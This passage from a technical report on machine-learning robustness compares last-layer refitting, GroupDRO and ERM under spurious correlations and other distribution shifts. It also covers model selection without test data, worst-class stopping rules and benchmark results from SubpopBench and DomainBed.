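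Refitting the last layer removed GroupDRO's advantage over ERM on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for GroupDRO before refitting, and 91.1% and 90.0% afterwards. Across six datasets, no specialised method beat ERM by more than one or two points after refitting, even though Izmailov and colleagues had tuned GroupDRO, but not ERM, for worst-group accuracy. The datasets included satellite images and chest X-rays, which look so unlike ImageNet photographs that a network can't simply reuse its pretrained features.

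The choice of backbone and pretraining mattered more. Networks with higher accuracy on the training distribution also tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after refitting. ERM followed by DFR reached 97% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds with ConvNeXt, a stronger image network.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) make a similar claim about new domains in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*. They argue that ERM's features are already sufficient and that the hard part is fitting a linear predictor that works across domains. They expect retraining the last layer on a small amount of data from the new domain to give excellent results. For domains without such data, they propose DARE, which adjusts the features of each training domain to a common form before fitting one linear predictor. DARE did as well as earlier methods or better.

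An experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues shows a limit of refitting only the last layer. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict. The standard ResNet-50 classified by shape in 21.4% of such cases. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. The frozen features contained some information about shape, but apparently not enough to replace texture.

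### Balancing the features and the classifier separately

Yang and colleagues tested the claim over a wider range of shifts. They split each network into a feature extractor and a classifier and trained each part in three ways, with ordinary ERM, balanced sampling and reweighting, so they could balance one part while leaving the other unchanged. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points, averaged over datasets with the same main type of shift.

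| Type of shift | Balanced features | Balanced classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance (label shift) | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance (attribute shift) | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Unseen attributes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The first two rows support Kirichenko and colleagues. For spurious correlation and label shift, the whole benefit came from the classifier.

Refitting does not help in the other two rows. Suppose 90% of a hospital's scans come from young adults and 10% from elderly patients, but the disease is equally common in both groups. Age then does not predict the label, so the classifier has no spurious weight on age to correct. If the network does badly on elderly patients, it is more likely because it has seen too few of their scans to learn good features. When an attribute value never appears in the training data, there are no examples of it to balance.

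Yang and colleagues conclude that ERM features are good enough only for certain shifts, but the evidence that better features help with attribute imbalance is weak. A gain of 1.1 points is small compared with the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of 2.3 points for ERM on MultiNLI alone. Their benchmark also leaves out attribute labels by default and balances by class instead. If that applied to this result, neither kind of balancing could have corrected an imbalance in the attribute.

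### A failure on language inference

*UNMASK*, published in August 2026, provides a counterexample. It finds the attributes that define the groups for DFR, so no person has to label them. The study compared ordinary DFR with a variant that updates every layer on the balanced data, using BERT and the more extensively pretrained RoBERTa. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Model and dataset | ERM | Last layer only | All layers |
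|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MultiNLI | 62.1% | 37.9% | 68.6% |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 71.3% | 70.9% | 74.0% |
| BERT, CivilComments | 59.0% | 71.8% | 67.0% |
| RoBERTa, CivilComments | 55.7% | 72.1% | 71.8% |

On CivilComments, refitting the last layer worked very well, and the automatic groups did as well as the hand-labelled ones in Kirichenko and colleagues' study. On MultiNLI, refitting lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy by 24 points. That group has only 87 sentence pairs, so the drop is about 21 pairs, too many to attribute to chance. The 6.5-point gain from updating all layers amounts to fewer than six pairs and is much less certain.

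*UNMASK* attributes the failure to the frozen features. The misleading patterns in MultiNLI, such as negation words and words shared between the two sentences, are spread over three labels, and a linear layer may be too simple to reweight them. In CivilComments, the patterns are mostly mentions of identity groups, and these mentions are concentrated in the toxic class.

This can't be the full explanation, because Kirichenko and colleagues also froze a BERT network trained on MultiNLI, and refitting the last layer raised its worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7%. They used held-out sentence pairs and balanced the label against negation, the attribute that defines the test groups. *UNMASK* instead reused training data and pooled balanced sets for nine patterns. Reusing training data is unlikely to be the only cause, since *UNMASK* did the same on CivilComments. The choice of groups may matter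 more, but no experiment has separated their effects.

The study's main results used an L2 penalty, and switching to the original recipe's L1 penalty does not seem to help. With the L1 recipe, BERT's overall accuracy on MultiNLI ranged from 51.5% to 79.7% across three seeds, while RoBERTa's stayed between 87.3% and 87.6%.

Refitting did make BERT less dependent on the nine patterns. When a language model rewrote sentences to remove them, BERT's predictions changed 62% less than before refitting, about the same reduction as updating all layers gave. The new classifier had stopped using much of the misleading information but had apparently also lost useful information. Updating all layers on the same groups avoided this loss, so BERT's features were at least part of the problem in this setting.

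### Few examples and noisy group labels

In April 2026 Delzer and Bender tested DFR with very little data. They trained ResNet-18 from scratch, usually on 800 images with only eight in each rare group. To give every method the same data, they took DFR's balanced set from the training images, so the set contained only 32 images. They used both true group labels and labels from the heatmap-clustering tool described earlier.

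The table shows worst-group accuracy for the five datasets on which the tool produced usable labels. In Squares, the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, and the background's brightness is the spurious attribute. The smile dataset has a watermark whose opacity matches the label, the tissue dataset has colour differences between hospitals, and in the follicle dataset, follicle size is a misleading guide to maturity.

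| Dataset | Images per group | Before DFR | True labels | Estimated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 8 | 1.8% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Squares, one rare group | 8 | 12.0% | 50.0% | 45.2% |
| Smiles, two rare groups | 8 | 7.3% | 34.1% | 18.8% |
| Tumours in tissue, one rare group | 8 | 42.1% | 60.5% | 57.5% |
| Ovarian follicles | 93 | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% |

With true labels, the changes on the four remaining datasets ranged from −2.4 to +13.8 points. GroupDRO, which updated all layers and used all the training images, had higher worst-group accuracy than DFR on seven of the eight datasets with eight images per group. DFR did better on the follicles, where it had 372 balanced images, but that test set has only about 150 images.

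Delzer and Bender attribute DFR's weak results mainly to memorisation. Most of the networks already classified nearly all of their 32 balanced images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and further training barely changed the last layer. The follicle network started with 81.6% accuracy on its balanced set, which left more errors to correct. Their version of DFR also continued training the old classifier, without a penalty, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues fit a new one. Fitting a new classifier would avoid the near-zero updates, but the features of eight memorised images may still be a poor guide to new images from the same group.

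Noisy labels hurt DFR more when they were less accurate for the rare groups. In the follicle data, 63% of the images that the tool assigned to the group of small, growing follicles belonged there, and DFR lost only 4 points compared with using true labels. In the smile data, 20% and 58% of the images assigned to the two rare groups belonged there, and DFR lost 15 points.

### Checking the last layer first

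On Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues' GroupDRO network started 21.8 points ahead of their ERM network, but refitting the ERM network's last layer improved its score by 22.3 points. Comparing only the original networks could have misled an engineer into thinking that GroupDRO had learned to recognise birds better.

Checking this takes little compute, because the engineer computes the features once and then fits a logistic regression. Kirichenko and colleagues did this for 1.2 million images in minutes on a single graphics processor, not counting the time to compute the features. GroupDRO requires training the whole network, usually several times to find good settings.

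The engineer should set aside some group-labelled examples before training the network, and keep some of those out of the refit to measure its effect. Before refitting, the engineer can also check the old classifier's accuracy on the balanced set. If accuracy is almost perfect there but poor on new examples from the rare groups, the network has probably memorised the set, and refitting on it will reveal little.

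If refitting the last layer on enough fresh examples raises ERM's worst-group accuracy to GroupDRO's level, there is little reason to retrain the network. If worst-group accuracy stays low or falls, as it did for BERT on MultiNLI, the engineer can update all layers on the same balanced data. A clear improvement would suggest that the features were limiting accuracy. A stronger backbone or more examples of the rare groups may then also help.

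## Choosing settings and stopping points without test data

Most of these methods have several settings, such as the learning rate, the strength of the L2 penalty and the epoch at which training stops. Engineers usually choose the values that work best on validation data. Under distribution shift, the validation data may not resemble the data the model will be used on, so the choice depends on an assumption about how the two are related.

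Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing them. A method may beat ERM when researchers choose its settings on test data but lose its whole advantage when they can't use that data.

### Three ways to choose a model for a new domain

DomainBed includes three selection criteria. In the simplest, the engineer sets aside part of each training domain (20% in DomainBed), pools these parts and selects the model with the highest accuracy on the pooled data. This assumes that the new domain resembles the training domains.

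In leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, the engineer trains one model per training domain for each combination of settings, holding out that domain and training on the rest. The engineer then picks the settings with the best average accuracy on the held-out domains and retrains with them on all the training domains. This method assumes that the training domains and the new domain come from the same population of domains. With four training domains and 20 combinations of settings, it takes 80 training runs plus the final one, and each of the 80 models trains on only three domains.

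Oracle selection chooses a model using labelled data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed only one evaluation on this data for each of 20 combinations of settings, using the final model, with no early stopping. They do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark algorithms, but it indicates how much results could improve with better selection.

In DomainBed, choosing settings by leave-one-domain-out validation gave ERM an average accuracy 3.2 points lower than choosing them on held-out data from the training domains, even though leave-one-domain-out seems to match the problem best. About four fifths of that gap came from Colored MNIST.

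### The reversal on Colored MNIST

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced Colored MNIST and the IRM algorithm. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only the digit's shape can't exceed 75% accuracy on average. Each digit is red or green, and the colour matches the label in 90% of images in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in a third.

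To find features that suit the same linear classifier in every training domain, IRM in practice minimises

$$\sum_e L_e(f) + \lambda \sum_e \left(\left.\frac{\partial L_e(\alpha f)}{\partial \alpha}\right|_{\alpha=1}\right)^2,$$

where $L_e$ is the loss in domain $e$ and the second term penalises a model $f$ if rescaling its output would lower the loss in some domain.

Colour triggers this penalty because its reliability varies across domains. The right log-odds for a colour-based prediction are 2.20 in the 90% domain and 1.39 in the 80% domain, so no single scale suits both. The right log-odds for a shape-based prediction are 1.10 in every domain.

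The table shows DomainBed's results for each hidden domain under the three criteria.

| Colour matches label in hidden domain | ERM, held-out | IRM, held-out | ERM, leave-one-out | IRM, leave-one-out | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72.7% | 72.0% | 46.0% | 49.3% | 72.3% | 72.7% |
| 80% | 73.2% | 73.2% | 46.6% | 49.5% | 73.1% | 72.8% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 65.2% |
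| Average | 52.0% | 51.8% | 34.2% | 36.3% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM's lead under oracle selection comes entirely from the domain with reversed colours. When that domain is hidden, a model that uses only colour correctly classifies 85% of the held-out images from the other domains, compared with 75% for a model that uses only shape. Selection on held-out data therefore favours settings that let IRM use colour, such as a small $\lambda$.

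When the reversed domain is one of the two training domains, colour matches the label in about half of the pooled training images. Colour then does little to help ERM predict the label, and both algorithms come close to the 75% limit.

Leave-one-domain-out fails in that case because each trial model learns from a single domain, where nothing shows that colour is unreliable. A colour-based model trained on the 80% domain scores about 10% on the reversed domain, and about 20% the other way round. A model that has learned nothing scores 50%, so the criterion favours settings with which the model barely learns. This would explain the results near 50% in the table.

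In the original paper, IRM reached 66.9% on the reversed domain and ERM reached 17.1%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz came close to 66.9% with IRM only when they used oracle selection. Always using a large $\lambda$ instead is risky. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the practical form of IRM can miss the intended invariance even in very simple problems, and can then do worse than ERM on new domains.

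An engineer who suspects that a model relies on colour can recolour the validation images at random. The colour-based model would then score 50% and the shape-based one 75%, so ordinary validation accuracy would select the right model. But the engineer has to know which attribute to randomise.

### Stopping by worst-class accuracy

Yang and colleagues compared stopping rules that need no attribute labels. They tracked several metrics on validation data during training and evaluated the model where each metric peaked. The table shows how many points of worst-group test accuracy each rule lost relative to an oracle that stops at the best point on the test set. Balanced accuracy is the average of the per-class accuracies. CXRMultisite combines chest X-rays from two hospital datasets, and the spurious attribute is which dataset an X-ray came from.

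| Metric used for stopping | Six selected datasets | All twelve datasets | Waterbirds | CelebA | CXRMultisite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | −1.8 | −2.4 | −0.8 | −5.0 | −6.9 |
| Balanced accuracy | −2.7 | −3.4 | −1.3 | −4.4 | −6.9 |
| Overall accuracy | −15.0 | −10.2 | −7.2 | −18.6 | −8.2 |

The first column covers the six datasets that Yang and colleagues chose to highlight as representative. The advantage of choosing settings by worst-class accuracy instead of overall accuracy is 13.2 points on those six and 7.8 points on all twelve, which is still large. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) also uses worst-class accuracy to choose settings when group labels are missing.

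The accuracy on a class is a weighted average of the accuracies on its groups, so worst-group accuracy can never exceed worst-class accuracy. If worst-class accuracy is low, the model must therefore be doing badly on at least one group. But worst-class accuracy can be high even when the model does badly on a small group, because a small group has little effect on the average for its class.

The invented models A and B from the start of this report show when worst-class accuracy works as a substitute. The Waterbirds validation set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds. Worst-class accuracy there is 77.5% for A and 90.5% for B, so it correctly selects B, which has the better worst group. If the validation set had the same mixture as the training data, with only 5% of waterbirds on land, worst-class accuracy would be 93.2% for A and 91.8% for B, and it would wrongly select A.

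CXRMultisite has this problem because its validation set is a random sample of the same data, in which about 90% of pneumonia cases come from one source and about 90% of healthy patients come from the other. Selecting by worst-class accuracy worked only slightly better there than selecting by overall accuracy.

CelebA's validation data are unbalanced too, but selecting by worst-class accuracy still saved 13.6 points. Only 15% of the training portraits show blond people, and the worst group, blond men, belongs to this rare class. A model that rarely predicts "blond" does badly on the whole class, so worst-class accuracy detects the problem. If the classes were equally common and the spurious correlation hurt both equally, worst-class accuracy would equal overall accuracy and add nothing.

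Choosing the model with the highest worst-class accuracy can also lead to too many false alarms. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease. One model correctly classifies 90% of both sick and healthy patients, and another correctly classifies 60% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. The first has higher worst-class accuracy, but only 8% of the patients it flags are sick, compared with 38% for the second. Yang and colleagues found this conflict in real data, where models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class. An engineer who cares about false alarms should set a minimum precision before comparing models.

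### Where to spend group labels

Labelling attributes takes human effort, so an engineer may have to choose between labelling training data and labelling validation data. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that the labels matter most in validation. In their study, balancing groups instead of classes raised average worst-group accuracy by 2.2 points with oversampling. Selecting models by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy cost between 10.4 and 24.4 points, depending on the method. (With undersampling, group labels in training were worth 9.2 points, but class undersampling was an unusually weak alternative.)

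That comparison exaggerates the value of validation labels, because average accuracy is a poor substitute for them. Yang and colleagues used worst-class accuracy instead and lost less than about 2 points on average.

Training labels can help methods designed to use them a lot. With them, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 77.5% to 88.7% for LISA, which blends training examples within and across attributes, and from 73.1% to 78.6% for GroupDRO. The higher figures also benefit from oracle selection, but ERM scored 69.1% with and without it, so most of the gain probably came from the training labels.

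The better use of group labels therefore depends on the validation set. If it contains plenty of examples from the rare groups, as in Waterbirds, worst-class accuracy ranks models reasonably well without group labels, so the labels may be more useful in training. If it has the same correlation as the training data, the first labels should go to validation, because otherwise the engineer can't tell whether any method has worked.

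The number of labels needed follows from the standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $m$ examples, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. For a true accuracy of 85%, the standard error is 12.6 points with 8 examples of the rare group and 3.1 points with 133, the number of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds validation set. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 320 examples.

Delzer and Bender kept the spurious correlation in their validation data, as a small medical study might have to. They found that the rare groups in that data were too small for reliable tuning. This is a problem even when every group label is correct.

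Class labels make rare examples easier to find. In data with the Waterbirds training mixture, an engineer would have to check the backgrounds of about 11,400 random photographs to find 133 waterbirds on land, but only about 2,600 photographs if they were all labelled as waterbirds.

Training may need fewer labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* proposes POTER, which reweights the training data using a small reference set. With about 60 reference examples, POTER reached 89.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 90.9% in its standard form. But it also uses group-labelled validation data to select models, so the whole procedure may need more than 60 labels.

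A version with no group labels reached 89.3%. It used the Waterbirds validation set as its reference, and that set balances the backgrounds within each class. The same result would be unlikely if the validation data had the training set's correlation between background and class.

### Selecting checkpoints before a refit

An engineer who plans to refit the last layer should compare checkpoints (copies of the network saved at different points in training) after refitting each one. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that worst-group accuracy before the refit reflects both the features and the old classifier. A checkpoint with good features can therefore score badly and be rejected, as Izmailov and colleagues' ERM network would have been in a comparison with GroupDRO on Waterbirds.

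Wang and colleagues refit the last layer of every checkpoint on group-balanced data and rank the checkpoints by worst-group validation accuracy. The ranking should use examples kept out of the refit, or it will favour checkpoints whose features make the refit examples easy to memorise.

### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data

Unlabelled data from the new setting are often easy to collect, and several methods use them to estimate a model's accuracy there. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a confidence threshold so that the share of validation examples above it equals the validation accuracy. It then estimates accuracy in the new setting as the share of new examples above that threshold. If a model is right on 90% of the validation examples, 90% of them exceed the threshold, and if only 78% of the new examples do, the estimated accuracy is 78%. Agreement methods instead measure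 how often different models make the same prediction on the new data. COTT compares the predicted classes on the new data with the true class frequencies in the validation data, and a large mismatch lowers the estimate.

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. They measured the rank correlation between estimated and true performance, which is 1 if a method ranks the models perfectly and −1 if it ranks them in reverse. The table shows three of the better methods overall and the average of all ten.

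| Dataset | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| PACS | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Waterbirds | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 0.06 |
| CelebA | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0.04 |
| CheXpert | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | −0.25 |

The methods worked well on new backgrounds in NICO++ and fairly well on new styles in PACS, but failed on the last three datasets. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models are overconfident on certain groups. A network that relies on the background may classify a waterbird in a forest as a landbird with high confidence, and ATC then counts this wrong prediction as likely correct. Agreement has a similar weakness, because models trained on the same photographs can make the same mistake.

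The test design explains part of the failure. For the last three datasets, the test data consisted only of the worst group, which for Waterbirds meant 642 waterbirds on land. A perfect model would label all of them waterbirds, which is far from the class frequencies in the validation data, so COTT would give that model a low score. COTT's strong negative correlations may therefore be weak evidence of how it would perform on a more ordinary mixture of groups.

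Yu and colleagues tested five other methods, including ATC and agreement, on one PACS class at a time. The average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79, so a test set with only one class is not enough to make these five methods fail. This supports the view that spurious correlation is the main cause.

One method, which compares average confidence on the new and validation data, scored 0.83 on Waterbirds but −0.75 on CheXpert, and an engineer without labels couldn't know which case applied. Unlabelled estimates are a reasonable aid when style or image quality changes, but they are not a sound basis for choosing between models when a spurious correlation is likely. With a hundred labelled examples from the new setting, the engineer could measure an accuracy of 85% with a standard error of 3.6 points.

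### A tuning procedure

An engineer can combine these results in the following order:

1. Write down the expected shift and choose the selection metric before training. Use worst-group accuracy for changes in the mixture of known groups, or worst-class accuracy if there are no group labels. For a new domain, start with held-out data from the training domains, and add leave-one-domain-out if there are many domains.
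2. Set aside validation data and a separate final test set. Check that both contain enough examples of the rare groups, and label more if they don't.
3. Tune ERM first, including its learning rate, weight decay, batch size and stopping point.
4. Give every rival the same starting point and search budget as ERM. Yang and colleagues tried 16 random settings per algorithm.
5. Evaluate checkpoints throughout training, after any planned refit of the last layer.
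6. Retrain the best version of each method with several new seeds, then use the final test set once.

Some methods need a larger search than others. In Idrissi and colleagues' study, the five best settings for class oversampling on CivilComments had worst-group accuracies from 52.6% to 68.3%. For group oversampling, the range was only 71.4% to 72.0%, so a short search would probably have found a good model.

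### When to believe a reported gain

A reported gain over ERM is credible only if both methods had the same information. Many methods that train without group labels still use them to select the final model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) states that it selects each method's best checkpoint by worst-group accuracy. This makes the comparison fair, but the results don't apply to an engineer who has no group labels.

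*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) tunes its own method on inferred groups and sorts the other methods by whether they use group labels in training, in validation only or not at all. It ran the other methods where published results were missing, with the same search budget as its own. Rerunning all of them would give stronger evidence, since the published results come from different searches.

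The gain must also be large compared with the variation between seeds. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 4.7 points across three seeds, so a 5-point gain over ERM could easily be due to chance.

Finally, the ERM baseline should be close to the best ERM result others have achieved with the same backbone. On Waterbirds, a new method with 80% worst-group accuracy would score 20 points higher than Sagawa and colleagues' standard ERM network, but more than 5 points lower than Idrissi and colleagues' ERM network.

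## Which methods win under which shifts

Yang and colleagues compared 20 algorithms on SubpopBench, a benchmark of 12 datasets of photographs, text, chest X-rays and clinical notes, using the same search budget and selection rule for each algorithm. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the one that did best on validation data and retrained the model with three random seeds. They trained more than 10,000 models.

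Their main results assume that attributes are unlabelled in both the training and validation data, so methods that normally balance groups balance classes instead. GroupDRO, for example, minimises the highest per-class loss.

### What the averages contain

| Method | Published average | Recomputed average | Recomputed, with attribute labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.9% | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| GroupDRO | 64.5% | 55.7% | 63.9% |
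| Resampling | 64.3% | 56.4% | 62.0% |
| Balanced softmax | 64.4% | 56.8% | 60.5% |
| CRT | 66.1% | 58.1% | 62.2% |
| DFR | 66.2% | 58.5% | 57.2% |

The published averages include some figures that are not worst-group accuracies. For three datasets (MIMICNotes, CXRMultisite and Living17), the paper's summary table disagrees with its detailed results. For example, ERM on MIMICNotes is listed at 80.4% in the summary, but its worst-group accuracy in the detailed results is 24.2%. The summary figures for Living17 are average accuracies. The recomputed averages use the detailed results throughout.

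In the published figures, GroupDRO has higher worst-group accuracy than ERM on seven of the 12 datasets, and its average gain across all 12 is 4.6 points. CheXpert, where worst-group accuracy rises from 41.7% to 74.7%, accounts for 60% of the total gain. The average gain on the other 11 datasets is 2.0 points.

With the recomputed figures, GroupDRO's average gain is larger, at 6.5 points, but even more concentrated. CheXpert and MIMICNotes account for 92% of it, and the average gain on the other ten datasets is less than one point.

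### Results on each dataset

The next table shows worst-group accuracy without attribute labels, along with the shifts Yang and colleagues identify in each dataset. In MIMICNotes, the task is to predict from clinical notes whether a hospital patient will die. MIMIC-CXR contains chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. ImageNetBG tests object recognition on swapped backgrounds, and Living17 tests recognition of living things from subclasses absent from training.

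| Dataset | Shifts | ERM | GroupDRO | Resampling | CRT | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Correlation, attribute, class | 69.1% | 73.1% | 70.0% | 76.3% | 89.0% |
| CelebA | Correlation, class | 57.6% | 68.3% | 74.1% | 69.6% | 73.7% |
| MetaShift | Correlation | 82.1% | 83.1% | 81.0% | 83.1% | 81.4% |
| CXRMultisite | Correlation, attribute, class | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
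| CheXpert | Attribute, class | 41.7% | 74.7% | 74.3% | 74.6% | 75.8% |
| MIMICNotes | Class | 24.2% | 62.6% | 67.1% | 73.1% | 67.3% |
| CivilComments | Attribute, class | 63.2% | 61.5% | 61.0% | 67.8% | 64.4% |
| MultiNLI | Attribute | 66.4% | 64.1% | 66.8% | 65.4% | 63.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute | 68.6% | 67.4% | 67.5% | 68.1% | 67.1% |
| NICO++ | Attribute, class, unseen | 35.0% | 31.1% | 30.6% | 33.3% | 38.0% |
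| ImageNetBG | Unseen | 76.8% | 76.4% | 77.7% | 78.2% | 74.4% |
| Living17 | Unseen | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 6.3% | 6.0% |

The largest gains are on CheXpert and MIMICNotes, where about 90% of the examples belong to one class. Balancing the classes corrects this imbalance directly. It also helps on CelebA, because the worst group, blond men, belongs to the rare class. On MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR, where the classes are close to balanced, no method in the table beats ERM by as much as half a point.

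Class balancing can fail completely, as it does on CXRMultisite. A classifier that only identified which hospital dataset an X-ray came from would be right for about 90% of each class, but wrong for every patient whose source and diagnosis don't match. GroupDRO performs almost exactly like this classifier, with an average accuracy of 90.4% over the two classes, 50.2% over the four groups, and zero in the worst group.

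### Higher worst-group accuracy can lower precision

Much of the gain from balancing classes comes from moving the decision threshold. The AUROC measures how well a model separates two classes regardless of the threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random example of one class higher than a random example of the other. On CheXpert, the AUROC was 85.4% for ERM and 86.2% for GroupDRO, although their worst-group accuracy differed by 33 points. On MIMICNotes, the AUROC was 85.2% for ERM and 85.1% for GroupDRO. An engineer could probably get most of these gains by adjusting the ERM model's logits, without retraining it.

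Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. The rare class in CheXpert is scans with no finding, so a false positive is an ill patient classified as healthy. For 1,000 scans, of which 100 have no finding, the published accuracies imply that ERM correctly classifies about 47 of the 100 as healthy and misclassifies about 60 of the other 900 as healthy. GroupDRO correctly classifies about 79 but misclassifies about 190. ERM might well be safer for screening, despite its lower worst-group accuracy.

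A model's precision on a class is the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. On CheXpert, the lowest precision for any class was 42.3% with ERM and 28.6% with GroupDRO. Yang and colleagues call this trade-off between worst-group accuracy and precision fundamental.

Waterbirds is an exception to the trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-class precision. With attribute labels, DFR raised worst-group accuracy there from 69.1% to 91.0% and worst-class precision from 60.7% to 77.5%. AUROC also rose, from 91.0% to 97.4%, so the new classifier separated the birds better instead of only moving the threshold. The trade-off therefore seems to come mainly from shifting predictions towards a rare class.

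Calibration follows a similar pattern. On CheXpert, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 5.0% with ERM to 21.3% with GroupDRO. On Waterbirds, DFR reduced it from 12.9% to 7.1%. Engineers who plan to use the predicted probabilities should check their calibration after any correction.

### What attribute labels change

With attribute labels, methods can balance the groups directly. The table below gives the average change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points. The four rows cover Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift; CheXpert and MIMICNotes; MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR; and the three datasets with unseen attributes. The table excludes CivilComments and CXRMultisite because they combine several shifts without a clear main one.

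| Main shift | GroupDRO, no labels | GroupDRO, labels | CRT, no labels | CRT, labels | DFR, no labels | DFR, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | +5.2 | +13.0 | +6.7 | +12.2 | +11.8 | +17.5 |
| Label shift | +35.7 | +39.1 | +40.9 | +31.0 | +38.6 | +4.8 |
| Attribute shift | −1.8 | +7.4 | −0.8 | +3.0 | −2.1 | +0.9 |
| Unseen attributes | −1.3 | −0.5 | +0.1 | +2.3 | +0.3 | −5.0 |

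The figures with labels are upper bounds, because Yang and colleagues selected every model in that setting, including ERM, by its worst-group accuracy on the test set.

The conclusion that existing algorithms bring little improvement under attribute imbalance seems too pessimistic when attribute labels are available. GroupDRO, which used these labels, raised worst-group accuracy from 68.9% to 74.4% on MIMIC-CXR, where the attributes are race and sex, and from 66.8% to 76.0% on MultiNLI. The MultiNLI gain may partly reflect the correlation between negation words and contradiction, but MIMIC-CXR has almost no correlation between attributes and label. The poor results without attribute labels are not surprising, because balancing classes can't correct an imbalance in race or sex.

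Labels also change the ranking of the methods. DFR has the highest recomputed average without labels and the lowest of the five corrections with them. Most of this reversal comes from two datasets. On MIMICNotes, DFR's worst-group accuracy was 67.3% without labels and 6.7% with them. Its AUROC with labels was still 84.5%, so the model could separate the classes but its threshold was in the wrong place. On NICO++, DFR's worst-group accuracy fell from 38.0% without labels to 23.7% with them.

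Attribute labels made little consistent difference for unseen attributes. ImageNetBG and Living17 have no attribute labels, so their changes in this setting come from selecting models on test data.

### Why this agrees with the results for new domains

In DomainBed, ERM achieves strong average accuracy on domains absent from training. The gains in SubpopBench are mostly in the worst-performing group among those already in the training data. These results are compatible, and the same models often show both patterns. GroupDRO's average accuracy was 79.2% on CheXpert, compared with 88.6% for ERM, and 83.2% on MIMICNotes, compared with 91.1% for ERM.

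The two benchmarks' results agree where they overlap. SubpopBench's datasets with unseen attributes are the closest to DomainBed, and no correction consistently beat ERM on them.

### Counting pretraining and augmentation as methods

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) reached a more optimistic conclusion than DomainBed. It compared 19 methods on six image datasets, training more than 85,000 models. The datasets ranged from simple drawn shapes to tissue scans from different hospitals and wildlife photographs from different cameras.

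They created three shifts from the same images. For a spurious correlation, they trained on all the images in which the label and attribute matched, plus a varying number of images without the correlation. For low-data drift (called attribute shift in this report), they included only a few images with certain attribute values. For unseen data shift, they removed some attribute values from training entirely. Every attribute value was equally common in the test set.

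Wiles and colleagues found that methods had improved on ERM, and that pretraining and data augmentation often brought large gains. Their baseline was a ResNet with neither, whereas DomainBed gave every algorithm, including ERM, a pretrained network and strong augmentation. Both studies therefore support pretraining and augmentation, and they disagree much less about specialised training objectives than their conclusions suggest.

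The best method for spurious correlations used CycleGAN, a network that learns to change one attribute of an image and keep the rest. In Waterbirds, it would turn a waterbird on water into a waterbird on land. This adds new examples of the rare groups, whereas reweighting only gives existing examples more weight. The method requires attribute labels and a generator that changes the background without altering the bird.

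On average across datasets, pretraining on ImageNet worked best for low-data drift, while CycleGAN, ordinary augmentation and most domain generalisation methods gave smaller gains. But the best method varied between datasets and attributes, and Wiles and colleagues found no easy way to choose one in advance.

Yang and colleagues also found that pretraining can help where changing the algorithm does not. They compared vision transformers, another type of image network, pretrained on either the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet or 3.6 billion Instagram photographs labelled by hashtag. The larger collection raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 33.3% to 50.0% on NICO++ and from 49.4% to 82.7% on Waterbirds. On CheXpert, correcting for class imbalance helped more. The larger collection raised ERM only from 40.4% to 52.5%, while DFR, which makes that correction, reached 71.5% with the smaller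 collection.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, explain ERM's strong results differently. They argue that most algorithms handle only one of two kinds of shift. Diversity shift comes from features that occur only in the training data or only in the test data, such as a new drawing style. Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both but whose relationship with the label changes between them.

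Let $p$ be the training distribution and $q$ the test distribution, and let $z$ be a feature that does not determine the label, such as the background. Let $S$ be the values of $z$ that occur in only one distribution and $T$ those that occur in both. The two shifts are then

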